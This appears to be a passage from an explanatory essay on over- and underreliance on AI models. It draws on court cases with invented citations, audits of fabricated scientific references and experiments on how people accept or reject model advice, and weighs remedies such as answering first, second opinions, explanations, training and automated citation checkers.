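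Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, analysed the database in October and found that 885 of the 1,492 American entries involved people representing themselves, while 587 involved lawyers. Many entries record only a warning, but 116 of the lawyers' entries record a professional sanction. In one recent appeal against a murder conviction, ChatGPT generated fictitious police testimony, and New Mexico's highest court fined the lawyer who used it (The Jerusalem Post, *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*).

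A lawyer can look up a case in minutes, whereas a patient may be unable to check medical advice. These lawyers relied on a model even though checking was easy, part of their job, and much less trouble than being caught. They didn't necessarily trust the model much, and some may have been short of time or help. Stanford CIS, a research centre on law and technology, found that most of the lawyers in a sample of 114 cases worked alone or in small firms. Researchers would need to know how many AI-assisted filings such lawyers make to tell whether they are more careless than those at large firms.

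The database also cannot show how common overreliance is, because it leaves out invented citations that nobody noticed, and nobody knows how many filings AI helped to write. Charlotin told Robert that there were not that many cases, all things considered.

Science has a similar problem on a larger scale. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 citations were invented in 2025 alone. They were especially common in papers by small teams and by early-career researchers. Journals and preprint sites caught only a fraction of them, perhaps because scientific papers, unlike court filings, have no opposing lawyer with a reason to look up every reference.

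### Rejecting good advice

Underreliance leaves much less of a record than overreliance. If a lawyer ignores a chatbot's correct warning that his argument is weak, he may lose the case, but no judge will write about the ignored warning. Most of the evidence therefore comes from experiments. Participants in Schemmer and colleagues' study rejected 70% of the advice that would have corrected a mistake. In Palod and colleagues' study of exam problems, people who saw only the model's answers rejected about 40% of the correct ones.

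Rejecting a right answer can be part of a reasonable policy. The model was right about only half of the hotel reviews in the experiment, and participants judged about 55% correctly by themselves, so they had little to gain by deferring to it. Underreliance is a more serious error when the model is clearly better. In the example of 100 questions, a user who ignored the model completely would score 50 instead of 70. If the model got 95 right, she would get 45 fewer right by ignoring it.

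Raees and Papangelis give several reasons why people reject good advice, including confidence in their own ability and a general aversion to algorithms. They also report that a poor first impression makes reliance less appropriate. The kind of mistake a person sees may matter too. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites two earlier studies in which people judged a model less accurate when it made errors on easy tasks rather than hard ones.

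Judging someone's ability at hard tasks by their performance on easy ones is sensible with people, because a pharmacist who cannot add up a bill may also get a dose wrong. It is less reliable with AI models, whose abilities are more uneven. A chatbot might miscount the letters in a word and still know a great deal about anticoagulants. A user who sees it fail at a simple task may then reject advice that is better than her own judgement.

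### Why the last errors are hard to catch

A more accurate model makes fewer errors, but its users tend to catch a smaller share of them. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises research on automation in which operators checked a system less as it failed less often. People watching for a rare signal also get worse at detecting it as it becomes rarer and as the task goes on.

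It is partly reasonable for users to check a model less as it becomes more reliable. If checking an answer properly takes five minutes and the model is wrong one time in five, a user finds an error every 25 minutes on average. If the model is wrong one time in a hundred, finding an error takes more than eight hours. Few people would keep checking unless a mistake could be very harmful. When they do check, they expect the answer to be correct because so many others have been.

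*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues from this that checking a highly accurate model's output can take more effort than checking a less accurate one's. That is plausible, but users may still be better off with the more accurate model. Suppose one model gets 20 answers in 100 wrong and its user catches 12 of the errors, so eight get past her. A better model gets five wrong and she catches only one. Her catch rate has fallen from 60% to 20%, but only four errors now get past her. A model that got ten wrong would leave her worse off than the first one only if she caught fewer than two of the errors.

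Greater accuracy can still increase the total harm if people use the model more, or for more serious matters. *Flow-by-Flow* gives the example of an agency that reviews applications. If AI triples the number of applications while better screening halves the agency's error rate, the agency wrongly approves 50% more applications than before. A user who has found a chatbot reliable for recipes may start to ask it about medicines. The decline in checking also matters when other people depend on that checking. A hospital that counts on its doctors to catch a model's mistakes should not assume that they will catch the same share after the model improves.

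The errors that remain may also be harder to recognise. Charlotin's database lists false quotations and misrepresented cases as well as invented ones. Anyone can check that a case exists by searching for it, but checking that it supports an argument requires reading the judgment. If models now invent fewer cases, lawyers who have learned only to look for fake ones will miss a larger share of the remaining errors.

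### Answering first, added friction and training

Designers can try to make users think before they accept an answer, an approach researchers call cognitive forcing. In the simplest version, users must give their own answer before they see the model's. Raees and Papangelis's review lists cognitive forcing among the measures that made reliance more appropriate, and *Trusting the Tool* (2026) reports that it reduces overreliance. It probably helps because users who have committed to an answer notice when the model disagrees.

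In 20 of the 22 experiments in the review, participants answered before they saw the model's advice so that researchers would know what they would have done without it. But chatbot users rarely write down an answer first. If answering first reduces overreliance, many of these experiments have probably underestimated how much people overrely on AI in ordinary use.

Answering first also has drawbacks. If it takes half a minute per question and prevents one wrong answer for every 50 questions, a user spends 25 minutes for each mistake she avoids. That is worthwhile for questions about medicines but not for recipes. Answering first can also make people cling to a bad first guess, which may partly explain why Schemmer and colleagues' participants rejected so many good corrections. And it is of little use to someone who has no idea of the answer. The woman with the sore back could only guess whether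 ibuprofen is safe, and her guess would not help her judge the model's reply.

Another form of friction is to withhold the model's answer and help people work the problem out themselves. An experiment in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) shows that this can have serious drawbacks. It compared showing people the model's top two answers with helping them on subtasks, using 122 low-confidence questions. The model was right on 46 of them.

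When the model was right, people who saw its answers were 25 percentage points more accurate than people who got help with subtasks instead. When it was wrong, the difference between the groups could have been due to chance. Withholding the answers therefore caused substantial underreliance without clearly preventing overreliance. However, people who saw the model's wrong answers adopted them more than half the time.

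Getting a second opinion also made reliance more appropriate in the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. For a chatbot user, this could mean calling a pharmacist or asking a different model. The second source is useful only if it tends to make different mistakes. Two models with similar training may give the same wrong answer, and their agreement would then make the user more confident in it.

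Explanations require less effort from users but have worked less well. The review found that the two most common types, which give similar examples or highlight the most influential features, had no effect on whether people relied on the model appropriately. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw examples were more likely to accept good corrections than people who saw highlighted features, but less likely to resist bad corrections than people who saw no explanation. They may have followed the model more whether or not it was right.

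*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a newer experiment, found a similar problem with wrong advice. Explanations in ordinary language increased appropriate reliance by only 2 to 4 percentage points overall. People overrode 40% of wrong advice without explanations and 38% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. Breaking the advice down by type of input made people less likely to override it when it was wrong, so more detail does not necessarily make them more critical.

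According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations reduce overreliance when they make it much easier to check an answer than to work it out alone. This may explain some of the mixed results. For example, a solved sudoku is easy to check, so showing the solution exposes any mistake. An argument about blood clotting doesn't make an answer easier for a patient to check, but a link to the right paragraph of an official leaflet would.

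A designer could also adjust the model's help to how much a user trusts it at the time. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) proposes that a system give supporting explanations only when trust is low, since at other times they might persuade people to accept wrong answers. A commercial chatbot would have to estimate each user's trust from her behaviour.

Training is the remedy that employers and professional bodies turn to most readily, but one court case suggests that it may not be enough. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes an American lawyer who filed false quotations from real cases, although he chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and the firm had trained more than 200 employees. After someone pointed them out, he submitted a correction that removed the quotation marks but still misdescribed the cases. The court ordered him to pay $2,500.

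A single lawyer's behaviour doesn't show that training fails, since nobody knows how many mistakes his trained colleagues avoided. A rising number of cases with invented citations doesn't show it either, because lawyers also use AI far more than they did. An opinion piece in the Canadian National Magazine counts seven decisions with fictitious citations in 2024, 80 in 2025 and 51 by mid-April 2026, and argues that no guide or warning has slowed the increase. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of law students in summer jobs at firms used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. The share of AI-assisted filings with invented citations could therefore have fallen while the total rose.

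In *Looks Fine to Me*, programmers checked the agent's work, but often in ways that could not reveal the defect. Telling them only to be careful would not have helped much, which suggests that better training might teach specific checks. Lawyers could learn to open each case they cite and find the passage that supports their argument, and patients could learn to look up both of their medicines in an official leaflet.

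Software can do some of this checking without the fatigue that affects people. Hicks describes free tools that compare citations with real court records, and Charlotin has built an automated reference checker. These tools work well for catching invented cases because whether a case exists is a yes-or-no question. A lawyer still has to read the judgment to know whether it supports the argument, but may be tempted to skip that step when the software finds no problems.
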